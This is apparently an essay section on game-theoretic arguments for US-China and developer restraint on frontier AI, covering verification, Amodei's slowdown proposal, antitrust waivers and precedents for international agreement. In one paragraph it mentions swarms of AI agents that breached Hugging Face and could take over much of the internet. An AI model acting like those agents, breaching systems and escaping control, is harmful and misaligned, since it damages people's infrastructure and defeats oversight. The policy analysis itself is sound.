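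### Restraint as a game for two players

The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* distinguishes between two simple games from economics that help to explain when two rivals will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each prefers restraint if the other holds back, but prefers to race if the other races. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

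The table shows a stag hunt with invented values. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides prefer joint restraint (4) to a race (2), but a side that restrains itself alone gets 0, while a side that races alone gets 3. Suppose the United States thinks that China will restrain itself with probability *q*. Restraint is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 - *q*), or *q* + 2. Restraint is better only if *q* is above two-thirds, so a government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will restrain itself would still race.

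*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the table, restraint is rational only if a state is confident enough about the other. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, addresses this by arguing that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

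Verification helps because it changes the payoffs. Suppose it exposes cheating early enough for the honest side to start again. Restraining alone is then worth 1 instead of 0, and cheating is worth 2 instead of 3. Racing is now worth 2 whatever the other side does, and restraint is worth 3*q* + 1, so the confidence needed falls from two-thirds to one-third. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries manage without trust by using shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In this model, they could do so by relying on a good chance of catching a cheat.

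Such verification is not ready yet. Inspectors could look for the data centre that a very large training run needs, since it is hard to hide. They would find it much harder to tell what the computers were doing, or how capable the resulting model was. Brundage and colleagues found that auditors can't yet rule out significant deception even at companies that cooperate, and a government's secret project would be even harder to check. Verification could start with the number and use of chips, but inspectors would need far more access to verify a line based on capabilities.

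The AI race may also not be a stag hunt. If a lone racer gained 5 instead of 3, each side would race even if it was certain that the other would stop, so more trust would not help. China-US Focus describes AI governance between the two countries as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. Which game applies depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is. A government will see a benefit in racing alone if it expects to control a much more capable model, but not if it expects to lose control of it. Verification can still help in a prisoner's dilemma, but it has to reduce the gain from cheating to below 4 to make restraint worthwhile.

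*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions rather than a single choice. Repetition gives each side more ways to respond to cheating, but only if neither expects to gain a decisive lead in one move.

The most serious objection to Martin and Kelly is that the United States and China are not in the same position. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If joint restraint froze the American lead, it might be worth 1 to China, while a race it could still win was worth 2. With those values, perfect verification would not help, because China would prefer the race even to an agreement that nobody broke.

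Salib thinks that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to restrict trade, to make racing less attractive to China. The threat may be less effective than it sounds. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that American chipmakers such as Intel, Qualcomm and Broadcom have earned more revenue in China than at home. China can also impose export controls, as it did in 2025.

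A pause that begins on the same day for everybody preserves the existing ranking, whereas a line at a fixed capability lets the others catch up, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop. A fixed line therefore answers much of Salib's objection, but the United States could object to losing its lead. An American president would accept such a line only if he thought that models beyond it were more dangerous than China catching up.

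### The developers ask for permission to cooperate

Developers face a similar game with more players. Suppose a company has four rivals and needs the same two-thirds confidence that all of them will stop. If it thinks each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to stop, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four will stop is 0.9^4, or 66 per cent. That is just below two-thirds, so the company would carry on even though it thinks each rival is very likely to stop.

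On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he wanted developers to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, rather than a complete stop. He was worried about large groups of AI agents working together, like those that had breached Hugging Face. He wrote that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

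Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. They would be free to publish their findings. The arrangement would remove one obstacle to independent testing, but Amodei did not propose a threshold at which the evaluators could make Anthropic halt a model.

He also asked the US government to mediate safety talks between developers, or to permit such talks through a narrow antitrust waiver. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, because companies can use them to keep prices high. Developers that agreed to stop at common limits, such as those Pachocki proposed in November, might fear a lawsuit even if their reasons were good. An American waiver would not protect them from EU competition law.

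A waiver could let the leading companies choose a line that suited their own models and burdened a newcomer, or delay products that were merely inconvenient to launch. The government could reduce these dangers by attending the talks and publishing any agreement. It could also set the line itself, so developers would not need an agreement with one another.

Constantin replied that much of what Amodei wanted had been law in the EU since August 2025, and that Amodei hadn't mentioned Europe once. Constantin is right that EU law already requires risk assessment, testing and incident reports. But Article 55 doesn't require embedded evaluators or a slower pace, so Anthropic could fully comply with European law without slowing down.

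Amodei was not alone. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) reports that more than a thousand people at AI companies had asked for a pacing mechanism in July, and that the leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments in September. Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) concludes that such warnings require urgent work on international law.

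Others want an American body first. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The White House was soon reviewing a version of the idea, according to a Lawfare podcast that cites Bloomberg. Such a body could give American developers one threshold instead of several. Foreign governments might then adopt that threshold for lack of a better one, but China would be unlikely to accept limits from a body led by its main rival.

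### Five degrees of agreement

Governments have options between a treaty and no agreement at all. They could agree on definitions, on tests, on notifying one another of a halt, on a common risk threshold, or on a joint duty to halt any model that reaches it.

| Degree | What governments would do | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Describe the same danger in the same words | The two capabilities in the Seoul statement |
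| Shared tests | Run the same evaluation in the same way | Joint exercises by the AI institutes |
| Mutual notice | Tell one another when a model crosses a line or has to stop | The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents |
| Shared level | Use the same figure | The 1974 limit on nuclear tests and the 1988 bank capital rule |
| Joint duty to halt | Stop whenever the figure requires it | The 1987 Montreal Protocol |

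Only definitions and tests have a precedent in AI, and both are incomplete. The Seoul definitions contain no numbers, and the institutes have not promised to accept one another's results. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes starting at about this point, with regular exchanges between technical experts from the two governments. Red lines and limits on release might follow, but only after the exchanges had restored some trust. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) likewise argues that the United States has an interest in AI safety even if it doesn't trust China or slow down. The drawback is that trust may take years to build, and OpenAI's models crossed a threshold less than three years after it was written down.

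An agreement between governments to notify each other of halts looks like the most achievable next step. The nuclear convention, which countries adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires them to report an accident that could spread radiation across borders, but not to agree on how safe a reactor must be. An equivalent for AI could have given European governments notice of the order against Fable 5. Washington's secrecy would be the main obstacle, although a government can announce a halt without revealing how it found the danger.

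Notifying regulators of a danger can also lead to similar halts without a common threshold. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, each using its own powers and judgement. But this approach did not produce agreement on when the aircraft was safe again. The United States let it fly in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

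Shared limits have good precedents outside AI, including one between hostile powers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because an explosion at the main Soviet site sent out stronger seismic waves than one of the same size in Nevada. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The two sides took 16 years to settle how to measure the size of an explosion, a far simpler quantity than a model's ability to help an attacker.

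Bank regulators agreed on a figure without a treaty. In 1988 a committee of central bankers and supervisors set banks' minimum capital at 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted this standard. Later rules let large banks calculate the risk weights with their own models, so two banks with similar assets could report quite different capital ratios. A common AI threshold would have the same weakness if developers chose their own tests and safety margins.

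A joint duty to halt has the weakest precedent. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which is close to what Salib suggests for AI. But the cuts followed a timetable, so nobody had to decide on short notice that a particular product had become too dangerous. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, whereas a developer that stopped at a shared line would have only its older models to sell.
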